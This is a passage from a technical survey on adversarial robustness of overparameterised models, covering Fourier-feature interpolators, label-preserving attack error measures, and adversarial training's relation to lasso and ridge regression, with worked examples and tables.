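In the regression model, the interpolator predicts poorly even without an attack. The cosine of the angle between the minimum-norm fit and w* is √(n/d), so the fit predicts the correct sign with probability 1 − arccos(√(n/d))/π. This is 75% at d/n = 2 and only about 61.5% at d/n = 8. Predicting the correct sign 97% of the time would require about 991 training examples per 1,000 features. The theorem therefore establishes robust overfitting, but not the combination of high clean accuracy and low robust accuracy found in the faint-feature model.

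The ridge penalty does not help if only the sign of the prediction counts. In this model, it scales down the weight vector, which leaves every sign unchanged, and turns it slightly away from w*. The minimum-norm fit has the smallest angle to w* of any ridge solution, so it has the highest clean and robust accuracy as a sign classifier. Ridge improves squared error only by making the predictions smaller. With faint features, however, a penalty turns the weights towards the informative feature and improves robust accuracy as well.

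In the classification experiments, penalisation still helped when only the sign of the prediction counted. But it lowered clean error as well as robust risk, so an ordinary test set would already have favoured the penalised model.

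## Fourier features on a one-dimensional input

Narang and colleagues study a model whose input x is a single number between −1 and 1, so that the adversary cannot use the many directions available in a high-dimensional raw input. The classifier computes thousands of features from x, but the adversary can only make x slightly larger or smaller.

The setup also rules out other common explanations for brittleness. Every training label is correct, the model can represent the true rule, and the number of training examples can grow without limit. The true label is +1 for every x, so no perturbation can change it. The constant function 1 therefore fits the training data exactly and has perfect clean and robust accuracy. The minimum-norm interpolator could in principle equal this function, but is often quite different. With adjusted features, the theory also covers labels given by the sign of a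 sine wave.

### Waves that agree at every training point

The features are the constant 1/√2 and the waves sin(kπx) and cos(kπx) for whole numbers k up to about B/2, where B is the total number of features. The n training points form a regular grid with spacing 2/n, and B is much larger than n.

The wave cos(nπx) completes exactly one cycle between neighbouring training points. If n is even, it equals 1 at every training point, and so do cos(2nπx), cos(3nπx) and so on. (An odd n only flips some signs.) In signal processing, these waves are called aliases of the constant function, because sampling them on this grid gives the same values as sampling the constant.

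The constant has N aliases, where N is (B − 1)/(2n) rounded down. Any mixture of the constant and its aliases fits the training labels exactly if their contributions add up to 1.

The feature weights determine which mixture the fit selects. Narang and colleagues minimise the sum of αⱼ²/λⱼ, where αⱼ is the coefficient on feature j and λⱼ is its weight, so a given coefficient adds less to the sum when its feature has a larger weight. They use B = n^p features, giving the constant feature a weight of n^(p−q) and every wave a weight of about 1. For a given p, a larger q lowers the constant's weight, so the fit favours it less. At q = p, all features have about the same weight.

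Sines and non-alias cosines average to zero over the training points, so they cannot help to fit constant labels, and the minimum-norm interpolator gives them no weight. It shares the fit among the remaining features in proportion to λⱼ times the feature's squared value at the training points. That squared value is 1/2 for the constant and 1 for an alias. If κ is the weight of the constant feature divided by that of a wave, then

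constant part = κ/(κ + 2N) and coefficient of each alias = 2/(κ + 2N).

Since κ is about n^(p−q) and 2N is about n^(p−1), the constant part is approximately 1/(1 + n^(q−1)). This has the same form as the signal n/(n + T) that survives among faint features, with T = n^q.

### Spikes at the training points and dips beside them

The aliases all peak together at the training points and mostly cancel elsewhere. Their sum has a closed form. For any angle θ,

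1 + 2·(cos θ + cos 2θ + … + cos Nθ) = sin((N + ½)θ)/sin(θ/2).

The right-hand side is the Dirichlet kernel, D_N(θ), a standard tool for studying how Fourier series converge. The learned function is therefore

f(x) = s + (1 − s)·D_N(nπx)/(2N + 1), where s = (κ − 1)/(κ + 2N).

At a training point the kernel equals 2N + 1, so f equals 1, as an exact fit requires. A short distance away the kernel is close to zero and f is close to s, which is slightly less than the constant part. In between, the kernel overshoots. Its deepest trough, right beside the training point, has a value of about −0.217·(2N + 1) when N is large. The lowest value of f is then

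s − 0.217·(1 − s),

which is negative when s is below about 0.178. Narang and colleagues round this threshold to one sixth. Above it, the learned function is positive everywhere and makes no errors at all. Below it, f has the wrong sign in a narrow dip on each side of every training point.

They compare the dips to two classical effects. In Gibbs' phenomenon, a sum of finitely many waves overshoots near a jump in the function it approximates. In Runge's phenomenon, a high-degree polynomial fitted at evenly spaced points swings widely between them. Here the fit in effect approximates an isolated spike at each training point with a limited range of frequencies, and the overshoot matters only because the surrounding function is so close to zero.

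### A worked example

The figures in this example were calculated for this report from the formula for f. Let n = 30 and B = 4,930, which gives 82 aliases and corresponds to p = 2.5. Let s = 0.1 (q ≈ 1.63), so that the constant feature has about 19 times the weight of each wave but competes with 82 aliases at once.

The learned function is 1 at each training point and about 0.1 almost everywhere else, but it dips to about −0.095 close to each training point. It is negative only at distances between 0.00046 and 0.00072 from a training point. The next dips are shallower and stay above zero. Training points are 0.067 apart, so the function is negative on about 0.8% of the inputs, which is the clean error.

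Every input is within 1/30 of a training point, and there is a dip on the side of that point nearer the input. An attack of size 1/30 can therefore move every input to a misclassified point, so robust accuracy is zero. Smaller attacks succeed less often, roughly in proportion to their size. The adversarial error is about 5% for an attack of size 0.001 and 32% for an attack of size 0.01. Random shifts of these sizes leave the error at about 0.8%, because they replace one random input with another.

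In the next table, s varies, with 30 training points and 82 aliases throughout. The squared error measures how far f is from the constant 1, so a model that always predicts zero has a squared error of 1.

| s | Mean squared error | Clean error | Adversarial error, attack of 1/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.8% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 6% | 100% |

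Regression is accurate only when s is close to 1. Robust classification only requires s to be above 0.178, and clean classification still works when s is much closer to zero. At s = 0.3 the model is a poor regressor but a perfectly robust classifier, so a poor fit to the function does not by itself make a classifier brittle.

Errors do little harm on clean data when they are concentrated near the training points, a pattern Narang and colleagues call spatial localisation. In the example, the aliases add a term with a standard deviation of 0.07 to a constant part of 0.105. They flip 0.8% of the signs, but would flip about 6.6% if they acted like Gaussian noise, as independent features do.

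Peng and Yang give an even purer example of localisation in a simulation with one input variable and 80 noisy training targets. They took an ordinary local polynomial fit and changed its values only at the training points, bringing it within 0.3 of every target. The median clean loss was 0.072 for both versions. Under an attack of size 0.05, the median loss rose to 0.158 for the original fit and 0.489 for the altered one.

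### Where regression, classification and robustness part ways

Narang and colleagues hold p and q fixed and let n grow. The constant part, 1/(1 + n^(q−1)), then tends to 1 if q is below 1 and to 0 if q is above 1, so regression and robustness both fail once q exceeds 1. Classification still succeeds until q reaches p.

| Range of q | Regression error | Clean classification error | Clean classification error, independent features | Adversarial error, attack of 1/n |
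|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to (p + 1)/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (p + 1)/2 to p | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The entries are limits as n goes to infinity. A bound on the clean classification error follows from the size of the Dirichlet kernel, which is at most 1/sin(θ/2), and therefore at most π/θ, for θ between 0 and π. So f can be negative only where θ is below π(1 − s)/(s(2N + 1)), and the share of inputs in that range is at most (1 − s)/(s(2N + 1)). For q between 1 and p, this bound is of order n^(q−p), which goes to zero. In the worked example the bound is 5.5%, well above the actual 0.8%, because it ignores the regions between the troughs where f is positive.

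The column for independent features comes from Muthukumar and colleagues. The constant part shrinks like n^(1−q), and the typical size of the contamination shrinks like n^((1−p)/2). With independent features, the constant part is therefore larger than the contamination for large n only if q is below (p + 1)/2. With Fourier features the typical size matters less, because most of the contamination is close to the training points.

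At q = p, the constant feature has no advantage over the waves, s is zero, and f has the wrong sign about half the time. The paper also gives an error of 1/2 for q above p, but the formula for f implies about 3/4. In that range s is negative, and the aliases sum to a negative number at most inputs.

The transition at q = 1 is sharp only in the limit of large n. Ignoring small corrections, the dips reach zero once n^(q−1) exceeds about 4.6. This takes about 30 training examples at q = 1.45, but more than four million at q = 1.1. Anyone who tested the model at q = 1.1 with a few thousand examples would therefore find no adversarial errors, although by the theorem every input becomes vulnerable as n grows.

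### Random training points and other features

Real training data do not form a grid. In simulations with p = 2 and training points drawn uniformly at random, Narang and colleagues found that adversarial errors appeared at about the same value of the constant part, though less abruptly. As n grew, the adversarial error for an attack of size 1/n approached 1 − 1/e (about 63%) rather than 100%.

A short argument accounts for this number. If every training point has a misclassified dip on each side, a test input is safe from an attack of size 1/n only if no training point lies within 1/n of it. A single random training point lies farther away than that with probability 1 − 1/n, and all n do with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which tends to 1/e. By the same reasoning, an attack of size 3/n would succeed on about 95% of inputs. Narang and colleagues offer the argument as a heuristic because they checked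 the assumption about dips only by plotting learned functions.

In *Harmless interpolation in regression and classification with structured features*, McRae, Karnik and colleagues (2021) proved a result about clean error that covers random points. It applies to features that are bounded and uncorrelated but not independent, including sines and cosines. If the fit favours a single feature, their conditions translate to q between 1 and 1.5 and p above 2q. Regression then fails while classification error approaches the best possible. They confirmed this gap in simulations with noisy labels and up to 3,162 training examples, using a version in which the fit favours a growing group of low frequencies.

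McRae and colleagues also show that random training points require far more features when the features are Fourier features than when they are independent. The matrix of inner products between training inputs can be close to a multiple of the identity only if the number of Fourier features is at least of order n². This is because the closest two of n random points on an interval are typically about 1/n² apart, and only waves with frequencies of about n² take clearly different values at the two points. McRae and colleagues did not study attacks, so the estimate of adversarial error for random points relies on simulation and the heuristic.

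Narang and colleagues also replaced the waves with Legendre polynomials, which are uncorrelated polynomials of increasing degree. On a regular grid, the learned function again spiked at the training points and overshot beside them. Clean error fell as n grew for every q they tried, and adversarial errors appeared through a similar transition, though this evidence is entirely empirical.

The remaining variant resembles a neural network with a fixed random layer. Each of its d features is a linear combination of all B Fourier features with random Gaussian coefficients, and training adjusts only the weights on these d features. Each feature contains a little of the constant and a lot of irrelevant waves, so none predicts well alone. As d increases, the error on new data shows double descent and approaches that of the original Fourier model.

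They prove this convergence for regularly spaced points and q above 1, with d = n^T. The clean error has the same limit as in the Fourier model if T > 6p − 1, and the adversarial error does if T > 6p + 1 − 2q. The condition for clean error is stricter because the random mixtures must not disturb a constant part that shrinks to zero, whereas the dips stay about 0.2 deep.

These conditions are far from practical. With n = 40 and p = 2, the first would require more than 40¹¹ features (about 4 × 10¹⁷). They are sufficient conditions, though, and in the simulations with the same n and p, the errors came close to the Fourier limit with far fewer features.

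With very few random features (d much smaller than B), adversarial examples persisted but were no longer more likely to be near a training point than far from one. This resembles the behaviour of independent features, but Narang and colleagues leave a proof for future work.

### Is the estimation at fault?

Narang and colleagues call their account an "estimation-centric explanation" of adversarial vulnerability, meaning that the problem is how training selects a function. The model supports this claim well in one respect, since neither the task nor the data forces the classifier to be brittle. A perfectly robust exact fit exists and is available to the training procedure. In the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, any highly accurate classifier has low robust accuracy.

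The spikes here come from the fitting rule rather than from noise, even though the threshold that Peng and Yang found for exact fits to noisy labels in one dimension is also of order 1/n. A flat function would have fit the same data.

The harmful choice in estimation is the norm that the fit minimises, that is, the weights that the modeller gives to the features, rather than exact fitting. On the regular grid with constant labels, adding a ridge penalty or stopping gradient descent early multiplies the whole learned function by a positive number below 1. This does not change the sign of f anywhere, so it removes no errors. Switching to the maximum-margin classifier does not help either, because every training point is a support vector and the solution is the same function.

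Every wave up to frequency B/2 has the same weight here, whereas common kernel methods give less weight to higher frequencies. Suppose instead that the constant has weight 1 and the waves at frequency k have weight 1/k². With 30 training points, the aliases begin at frequency 30 and have a total weight of about 0.002. The minimum-norm fit then stays above 0.99 everywhere, so it is perfectly robust.

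Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, help to explain why anyone would consider equal weights at all. They studied noisy regression in a fixed number of dimensions. For a broad class of common kernels, they proved that fitting the noise leaves an error that does not go away with more data. Harmless fitting requires functions with very large derivatives, and they obtain these by adding a narrow spike to a smooth kernel. The weighting of Narang and colleagues has the same structure, with the constant as the smooth part and the sum of waves as the spike. In low dimension, then, the steepness that makes it possible to fit noise with little clean error also creates an opening for small attacks. (Haas and colleagues did not test attacks.)

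The number of features also grows with the data, as n^p. If it stayed fixed, more data would fix the problem, because a finer grid has fewer aliases. In the worked example, keeping the 4,930 features and their weights but doubling the number of training points to 60 leaves 41 aliases and raises s to about 0.181. The dips then stay just above zero, and every error disappears. The theorem's claim that brittleness persists with unlimited data therefore assumes that the number of features keeps growing with the data.

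An attack of size 1/n is half the grid spacing, so it is always just large enough to move any input onto a training point. This budget shrinks to zero as n grows, but that does not in itself weaken the result, because an adversary with any fixed budget ε can do at least as much once n exceeds 1/ε.

A more serious limitation is that every experiment in the paper uses a one-dimensional input. In d dimensions, the distance from a new input to the nearest of n training points is roughly of order n^(−1/d). For 50,000 training points spread evenly over a 20-dimensional unit cube, this is about 0.6, ignoring constants, which is more than half the width of the cube. A small attack on a new input could therefore rarely reach errors that lie only beside training points. If localised errors were the main cause of brittleness in image classifiers, successful attacks would usually end close to a training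 image, and none of these experiments tests whether they do.

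## Attacks that preserve the true label

An attack on the Fourier model cannot change the true label. With most data, an attack may fool the model or change the input's true label, and an ordinary robustness test counts both as errors. It also counts inputs that the model misclassified before the attack. Vilucchio and colleagues separate these cases with three error measures, and they find that adding features can raise one measure while lowering another.

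### Three ways to count errors

Each measure is a share of test inputs, for attacks of size at most ε:

- Robust error is the share for which some perturbation makes the model's answer differ from the true label. It equals one minus robust accuracy.
- Consistent robust error is the same share when the adversary may use only label-preserving perturbations, which leave the true rule's score unchanged.
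- Consistent boundary error is the share that the model classifies correctly at first but misclassifies after some label-preserving perturbation.

The adversary may also leave the input alone, so an input that the model already gets wrong counts towards robust error and consistent robust error. It follows that

consistent robust error = clean error + consistent boundary error.

*Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) uses the same split for ordinary robust error, which does not require the attack to preserve the true label.

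The fitted weights are again (2, 1, −2), and the first feature alone determines the true label. An l2 attack of size 0.6 can shift the score by at most 1.8, or by at most 1.34 if it must preserve the true label. All four inputs in the table have the true label +1.

| Input | Fitted score | Robust error | Consistent robust error | Consistent boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 3 | no | no | no |
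| (1, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | counts | no | no |
| (1, 0, 0.5) | 1 | counts | counts | counts |
| (1, 0, 1.5) | −1 | counts | counts | no |

If these inputs were equally likely, clean error would be 25%, robust error 75%, consistent robust error 50% and consistent boundary error 25%.

The consistent measures only allow attacks that leave the true score unchanged, which is stricter than preserving the true label. For example, the unrestricted attack on (1, 0.5, 0.5) lowers the first feature from 1 to 0.6. The true label is still +1, but the consistent measures exclude this attack because the true score has changed. They can therefore miss perturbations that fool the model without changing the true label.

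### When a label-preserving attack exists

A label-preserving perturbation satisfies ⟨w*, δ⟩ = 0, so subtracting any multiple μ of the true weights w* from the fitted weights w leaves the shift ⟨w, δ⟩ unchanged. By Hölder's inequality, the shift is then at most ε‖w − μw*‖_q for every μ. Let D be the smallest value of ‖w − μw*‖_q. Vilucchio and colleagues prove that the adversary can reach this tightest bound, so a label-preserving attack can flip the model's answer exactly when

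εD ≥ |⟨w, x⟩|.

Under l2, D is the length of w⊥, the part of the fitted weights orthogonal to the true ones. Under other norms, D can be smaller than the dual norm of w⊥. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1, 1), the fitted weights are (3, 1, 1) and the attack is l-infinity, whose dual norm is l1. Then w⊥ is (1.33, −0.67, −0.67), which has an l1 norm of 2.67. Subtracting the true weights from the fitted weights leaves (2, 0, 0), which has an l1 norm of only 2, and this is the value of D. The adversary attains this value by raising the first feature by ε and lowering each of the others by ε/2.

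The condition holds for any distribution of inputs. For Gaussian inputs whose score has standard deviation σ, the formula used for the faint features carries over with D in place of ‖w⊥‖₂, and the probability that an attack exists is

2Φ(εD/σ) − 1.

This probability includes flips from a wrong answer to a right one, so it differs from the boundary error. The next table compares the measures for features of variance 1, noiseless labels and an l2 attack of length 1. In this setting, every value depends only on c, the cosine of the angle between the fitted and true weights.

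| c | Clean error | Inputs whose answer can flip | Consistent boundary error | Consistent robust error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 68.3% | 34.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.3 | 40.3% | 66.0% | 36.6% | 76.9% | 78.3% |
| 0.6 | 29.5% | 57.6% | 35.2% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| 0.9 | 14.4% | 33.7% | 22.4% | 36.8% | 68.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68.3% |

Even the true rule has a robust error of 68.3%, the baseline for an unrestricted attack of this length, but its consistent robust error is zero. In this setting, a label-preserving adversary with budget ε does exactly as much damage as an unrestricted one with budget ρε, where ρ = D/‖w‖_q. Vilucchio and colleagues also prove that consistent robust error is at least ρ times robust error. When they trained classifiers on growing amounts of data, the two errors started at the same value and consistent robust error fell faster, as in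 the table.

Boundary error rises from 34.1% to 36.6% as c goes from 0 to 0.3, even though the model becomes more accurate and an attack can flip fewer of its answers. Some inputs that the model used to get wrong are now just on the correct side of the boundary, where a small attack can push them back, so they count towards boundary error instead of clean error. A rise in boundary error therefore doesn't by itself mean that a model has become easier to attack. Dividing boundary error by clean accuracy gives the share of correct answers that an attack can make wrong, and this share falls from 68% to 61%.

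### Near-certain attacks in high dimension

Vilucchio and colleagues give each of the d features a variance of 1/d, so a typical input has a length of about 1 in any dimension. An attack of fixed size ε is then a fixed fraction of the input's length, and under l2 the probability that a label-preserving attack exists becomes

2Φ(ε√d·√(1 − c²)) − 1.

Suppose c = 0.99 and the attack is 10% as long as the input. Clean error is 4.5% for every d, because it depends only on the angle between the learned and true weights. But the attack can flip the prediction on 11% of inputs at d = 100, 84% at d = 10,000 and practically 100% at d = 1,000,000. Only perfect alignment with the true weights prevents this growth. The same growth occurs under every l_p attack with p above 1 if the errors in the weights are spread over the features like random noise.

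The growth with dimension depends on how the attack scales. At d = 10,000, a tenth of the input's length equals ten standard deviations of a single feature. If the adversary's budget were a fixed number of standard deviations, as in the table above, the probability would not depend on d. At d = 10,000, even the true rule would have a robust error close to 100% under an unrestricted attack of a tenth of the input's length, so we could not use ordinary robust error to tell good models from bad ones.

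The formula suggests either reducing D or aligning the weights better with the true ones. Vilucchio and colleagues regard alignment as largely outside the statistician's control, and recommend reducing D by penalising the norm dual to the attack norm. With equal variances and an l2 attack, these remedies are equivalent because only the angle between the learned and true weights matters.

Part of the gap between the fitted rule and the true one is called irreducible at finite data because a limited sample leaves some angle between the two weight vectors, and no choice of penalty or training attack removes it completely. Suppose the fitted weights are the average of n training inputs in d dimensions, each multiplied by its label. If c is the cosine of the angle, then 1 − c² ≈ (π/2)·(d/n) when n is much larger than d. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this method would need about 100 million examples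 to keep the share of vulnerable inputs at 10%. A better method would need fewer, but the number would still grow with the dimension.

If the features have unequal variances, vulnerability also depends on where the errors in the weights lie. Vilucchio and colleagues compare two rules with the same alignment and the same length of w⊥, one with w⊥ in high-variance directions and the other with w⊥ in low-variance directions. The second is more vulnerable because its scores are typically closer to zero. In one of their settings, with 1,024 dimensions, c = 0.5 and variances that fall like 1/i, the formula implies that the difference is equivalent to making the attack about 26% larger. The faint-feature model is a more extreme case of the same effect.

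### Hidden variables behind noisy features

To study the effect of extra features, Vilucchio and colleagues use a latent-variable model. The true label depends on d hidden variables z through the score ⟨w*, z⟩. The classifier sees only p features,

x = Fz + u,

where F is a fixed matrix and u is noise. Ribeiro and Schön's latent regression model has the same form, but with a fixed number of hidden variables. Here d grows along with n and p.

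In the version they analyse, with p at least d, each of the first d features is one hidden variable with variance 1/d, plus noise with variance 1/p. The other p − d features are pure noise. They report that a random F gives the same qualitative results.

Increasing p therefore adds irrelevant features and reduces the noise on the useful ones. At p = d, the noise in a useful feature has the same variance as the signal, while at p = 10d it has a tenth of the signal's variance. Some of the gain from extra features comes from better measurements rather than from having more weights.

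The adversary changes the hidden variables while keeping ⟨w*, z⟩ constant, and the change reaches the observed features through F. The adversary cannot alter the pure-noise features, which rules out the attack that succeeded in the faint-feature model. If θ denotes the fitted weights on x, an attack exists under the same condition as before, except that D is computed with Fᵀθ in place of w and the score includes the noise.

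Weight on the pure-noise features makes the score vary more without helping the adversary change it. Vilucchio and colleagues note that a model can lower the probability of an attack in this way, and they relate this to the conditions for benign overfitting. But a low probability of attack is of little use on its own, because a model that put all its weight on pure-noise features would be impossible to attack and no better than guessing, with a consistent boundary error of zero and a consistent robust error of 50%.

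### The effect of adding features

Like Donhauser and colleagues, Vilucchio and colleagues fit the classifier by adversarial training (on worst-case perturbed examples) with a ridge penalty. They tune the training attack size and penalty strength together for each setting. Their formulas are exact in the limit where n, d and p grow in fixed proportion and the attack shrinks with dimension, as 1/√d for l2 attacks. They compare the formulas with ten simulations per setting at d = 500.

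As the ratio p/n rises over the plotted range, robust error and consistent boundary error rise slightly, while consistent robust error falls. The fall is steeper when there are more training examples per hidden variable. Consistent robust error is the sum of clean error and consistent boundary error, so clean error must fall by more than consistent boundary error rises.

More training data lowered all three measures. But the curves for different numbers of features cross, so the best number depends on the amount of data.

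Vilucchio and colleagues write in the abstract on the conference's programme page that models become more vulnerable to label-preserving perturbations as they become more overparameterised. Over this range, boundary error rises with overparameterisation, but consistent robust error does not. Part of the rise in boundary error may come from inputs that the model has only just learned to classify correctly, as in the table of cosines.

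They also analyse the limit in which p/d goes to infinity while n/d stays fixed. For the logistic loss, noiseless labels and l2 attacks, they derive that consistent robust error eventually rises and boundary error eventually falls, reversing their earlier trends. With ε̃ = ε√d, the limits are Φ(ε̃) for consistent robust error and Φ(ε̃) − 1/2 for boundary error. At ε̃ = 1 these are 84.1% and 34.1%, the same values as for a model with c = 0, which implies that with enough features the model's predictions become no better than chance.

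That is hard to reconcile with the model. As p grows, the noise on each useful feature vanishes, and the total contribution of the pure-noise features to a new input's score shrinks. The label-weighted average of the training inputs, which ridge regression with a strong penalty approximates, would then have a clean error of about 23% at n = 2d. The reversal needs independent confirmation, ideally from simulations at very large p/d.

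### Checks on a small network and on images

Vilucchio and colleagues repeated the experiment with a two-layer neural network in place of the linear classifier. They kept 1,000 hidden variables and raised the number of features from 1,000 to 16,000, with 2,000 to 4,000 training examples. They searched for attacks about 5% as long as the vector of hidden variables, using repeated gradient steps that kept the true score constant. Averaged over ten runs, robust error and boundary error rose with the number of features and consistent robust error fell, as in the linear theory.

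The network had 256 hidden units throughout. Its number of weights grew because the inputs became longer, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a network becomes wider. The experiment also used ordinary training, without attacks, whereas the main linear results use tuned adversarial training.

The image experiments use zeros and ones from MNIST, and sandals and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing photographs. The consistent measures require a known true rule, and these images don't have one. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore computed 784 random Fourier features from each image and treated them as the hidden variables. They trained a linear support vector machine on these features and used its predictions as the true labels. The classifier under test received noisy transforms of the Fourier features, and the adversary changed the Fourier features, not the pixels.

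Boundary error again rose with overparameterisation, but consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the number of training examples, so these experiments support only part of the pattern. The training attack and the penalty were fixed here instead of tuned, which may explain some of the difference.

### Does overparameterisation hurt robustness?

Whether extra features harm robustness in the latent-variable model depends on which errors matter. If every wrong answer under attack is equally bad, the relevant measure is consistent robust error, which extra features reduce over the range that Vilucchio and colleagues plot. Boundary error matters more to someone who has checked a model's answers on clean inputs and wants to know how many of them an adversary could spoil. Extra features do some harm by that measure. The rise in ordinary robust error is the weakest evidence of a fault in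 the trained model, because ordinary robust error also counts attacks that change the true score.

The model's hidden variables are Gaussian, although Vilucchio and colleagues cite work showing that Gaussian models often predict the behaviour of more complex data in high dimension. The formulas also assume that the numbers of examples, hidden variables and features grow in proportion. They may not apply when there are far more examples than features, or when the attack's size stays a fixed fraction of the input's length.

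The theory also does not include feature learning. The matrix F stays fixed while training adjusts the weights on its outputs, so the linear classifier cannot replace noisy features with better ones, as a deep network might. The small network could in principle learn better features, but it was trained on data from the same Gaussian model.

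## Adversarial training of overparameterised linear models

Adversarial training fits a model to the worst perturbed version of each training example. Training a neural network this way requires a search for that perturbation, usually at every step, but for a linear model a formula gives it, so the effect of adversarial training on the weights can be derived. Depending on the size and direction of the training attack, adversarial training can leave an overparameterised model unchanged, act like a familiar regularisation penalty, or lower robust accuracy.

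### A convex problem with a norm in it

Since the worst perturbation adds ε‖w‖_q to each absolute error in regression, adversarial training minimises the average over the training set of

(|yᵢ − ⟨w, xᵢ⟩| + ε‖w‖_q)².

The problem no longer contains a maximisation over perturbations. Both terms in the bracket are convex in w and never negative, so the whole expression is convex and every local minimum is global. In classification, the adversary lowers every margin by the same amount, ε‖w‖_q, so a loss ℓ(yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩) becomes ℓ(yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − ε‖w‖_q). *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) derives both forms from one theorem about convex losses.

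Expanding the square in the regression form gives

mean squared error + 2ε‖w‖_q × mean absolute error + ε²‖w‖_q².

Lasso (regression with an l1-norm penalty) and ridge regression use a penalty of fixed strength, but here the strength of the middle term depends on how badly the model currently fits the data.

### Small training attacks change nothing

Suppose there is one training example, with target 1 and an input x of length 1, and the weights are a·x. Under an l2 attack the objective is (|1 − a| + ε|a|)². As a rises from 0 to 1, the error term |1 − a| falls at rate 1 and the norm term ε|a| grows at rate ε, so the minimum is at a = 1 for any ε below 1 and at a = 0 for any ε above 1. Ridge regression gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which does not fit the example exactly for any λ > 0.

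The same thing happens with many examples. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that when the training inputs are linearly independent and d exceeds n, adversarial training returns a minimum-norm interpolator for every ε up to a threshold

ε̄ = 1/(n·max|αᵢ|),

and for no larger ε. The vector α maximises ⟨α, y⟩ subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1, where X has the training inputs as its rows and the norm is the one that limits the attack. Each αᵢ is the rate at which the smallest possible norm changes as target i changes. Missing example i by a small amount e therefore saves about 2ε²‖w‖_q·|αᵢ|e through the shorter weights and costs 2ε‖w‖_q·e/n through the error. The saving is larger only if ε exceeds 1/(n|αᵢ|), and the example with the largest |αᵢ| sets the threshold.

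Training against l2 attacks gives the exact fit to the training data with the smallest l2 norm, and training against l-infinity attacks gives one with the smallest l1 norm. For the single input (2, 1, −2) with label +1, l2 training returns (2, 1, −2)/9 for any ε up to 3. For ε up to 2, l-infinity training can split a total absolute weight of 1/2 between the first and third features in any proportion. The solutions include (0.5, 0, 0), which matches the true rule, and (0, 0, −0.5), which ignores the only informative feature.

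In the faint-feature model with T = 100, αᵢ equals the residual on example i divided by T‖w‖₂. The largest residual among 1,000 examples is about 1.5, so the threshold is about 0.14. Training this model on l2 attacks of size 0.1 would return the ordinary minimum-norm interpolator, which has a robust accuracy of 19% under a label-preserving attack of size 0.5.

A high threshold nevertheless guarantees small weights. Ribeiro and colleagues show that the dual norm of the interpolator is at most the average size of the targets divided by ε̄. In their experiments, the threshold rose relative to the typical size of an input as they added features. The guarantee applies only if the interpolator minimises the dual of the norm used to measure the attack. For the minimum-l2-norm interpolator under l-infinity attacks, their bound on the damage is larger by a factor of √d, in line with the growth of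 the l1 norm when inputs keep a fixed length.

### Larger attacks act like lasso or ridge

Above the threshold, the model stops fitting every example and the norm term starts to shrink the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues show that training against l-infinity attacks has exactly the same solutions as lasso, with a different penalty strength, when the targets are positive, the features are centred and the weights are small. The match is approximate when the features are distributed symmetrically around zero. A similar argument links l2 attacks to ridge regression. On medical records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, the weights from l-infinity training were almost indistinguishable from those of lasso, including which ones were zero.

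Ridge weights shrink gradually as the penalty grows, whereas l2 adversarial training sets every weight to zero once the attack is large enough. In Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, this happened on the diabetes data at an attack size of about 0.3. The later paper shows that the zero model is optimal exactly when the attack size ε is at least ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, where the numerator uses the attack's norm.

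For the faint-feature model, this second threshold is about 0.86. The table shows the results of applying the near-orthogonality argument to training with squared error and l2 attacks. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a label-preserving l2 attack of size 0.5.

| Size of training attack | Tail norm / w₁ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.14 | 2.6 | 97% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 99% | 66% |
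| just below 0.86 | 0.4 | over 99% | 84% |
| above 0.86 | all weights zero | none | none |

Training on the test attack helps a great deal, but training on a stronger attack helps more. Just below the second threshold, the weights are tiny and point along the label-weighted average of the training inputs, a direction that already did well in this model. Ribeiro and colleagues also found in simulations that the best training attack was not always the same size as the test attack.

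Adversarial training has a practical advantage over lasso when the noise level is unknown. To guarantee a small prediction error on the training inputs, lasso needs a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. For l-infinity training, an attack size of order √(log d / n) is enough whatever the noise level, because the mean absolute error in the middle term rescales the penalty. With many examples, this attack size is above the interpolation threshold, so the guarantee does not extend to exact fits. In an experiment predicting a trait of wheat plants from 1,000 genetic features, tuned l-infinity training and tuned lasso both had much lower test error than the minimum-l1-norm interpolator. The test errors of all three methods became similar as the number of features grew.

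### Matching the penalty to the attack

The construction of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, shows how much the choice of norm can matter. Each weak feature has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label, so giving it a positive weight w adds 0.03w to the average margin, but an l-infinity attack of size 0.06 reduces the margin by 0.06w. The weight also adds noise, which cannot lower the average of a convex loss. With unlimited data, l-infinity training therefore gives every weak feature a weight of zero and keeps only the strong one, for a robust accuracy of 95%.

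An l2 penalty does not do this, because a large number of small weights adds very little to the l2 norm. As the penalty's strength increases, the weights turn towards the label-weighted average of the inputs, which failed against this attack.

With limited data, the advantage is less certain. Given 1,000 examples, the sample mean of a weak feature has a standard error of about 0.03, so roughly 17% of the weak features have sample means above 0.06, and some of these would probably receive weight. A larger training attack would exclude more of them, which is consistent with the √(log d / n) rule, as √(log d / n) is about 0.1 here before constants.

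The l1 norm suits an l-infinity adversary and a true rule that uses few features, but against an l2 adversary, the average of the weak features was the more robust rule.

### The price in clean accuracy

With unlimited data, how much clean accuracy does robustness cost? Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, answer this exactly for independent Gaussian features of variance 1, targets ⟨w*, x⟩ plus noise of variance σ², and unrestricted l2 attacks. The clean risk is R = σ² + ‖w − w*‖₂², and the adversarial risk is

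R + 2ε·√(2/π)·‖w‖₂·√R + ε²‖w‖₂².

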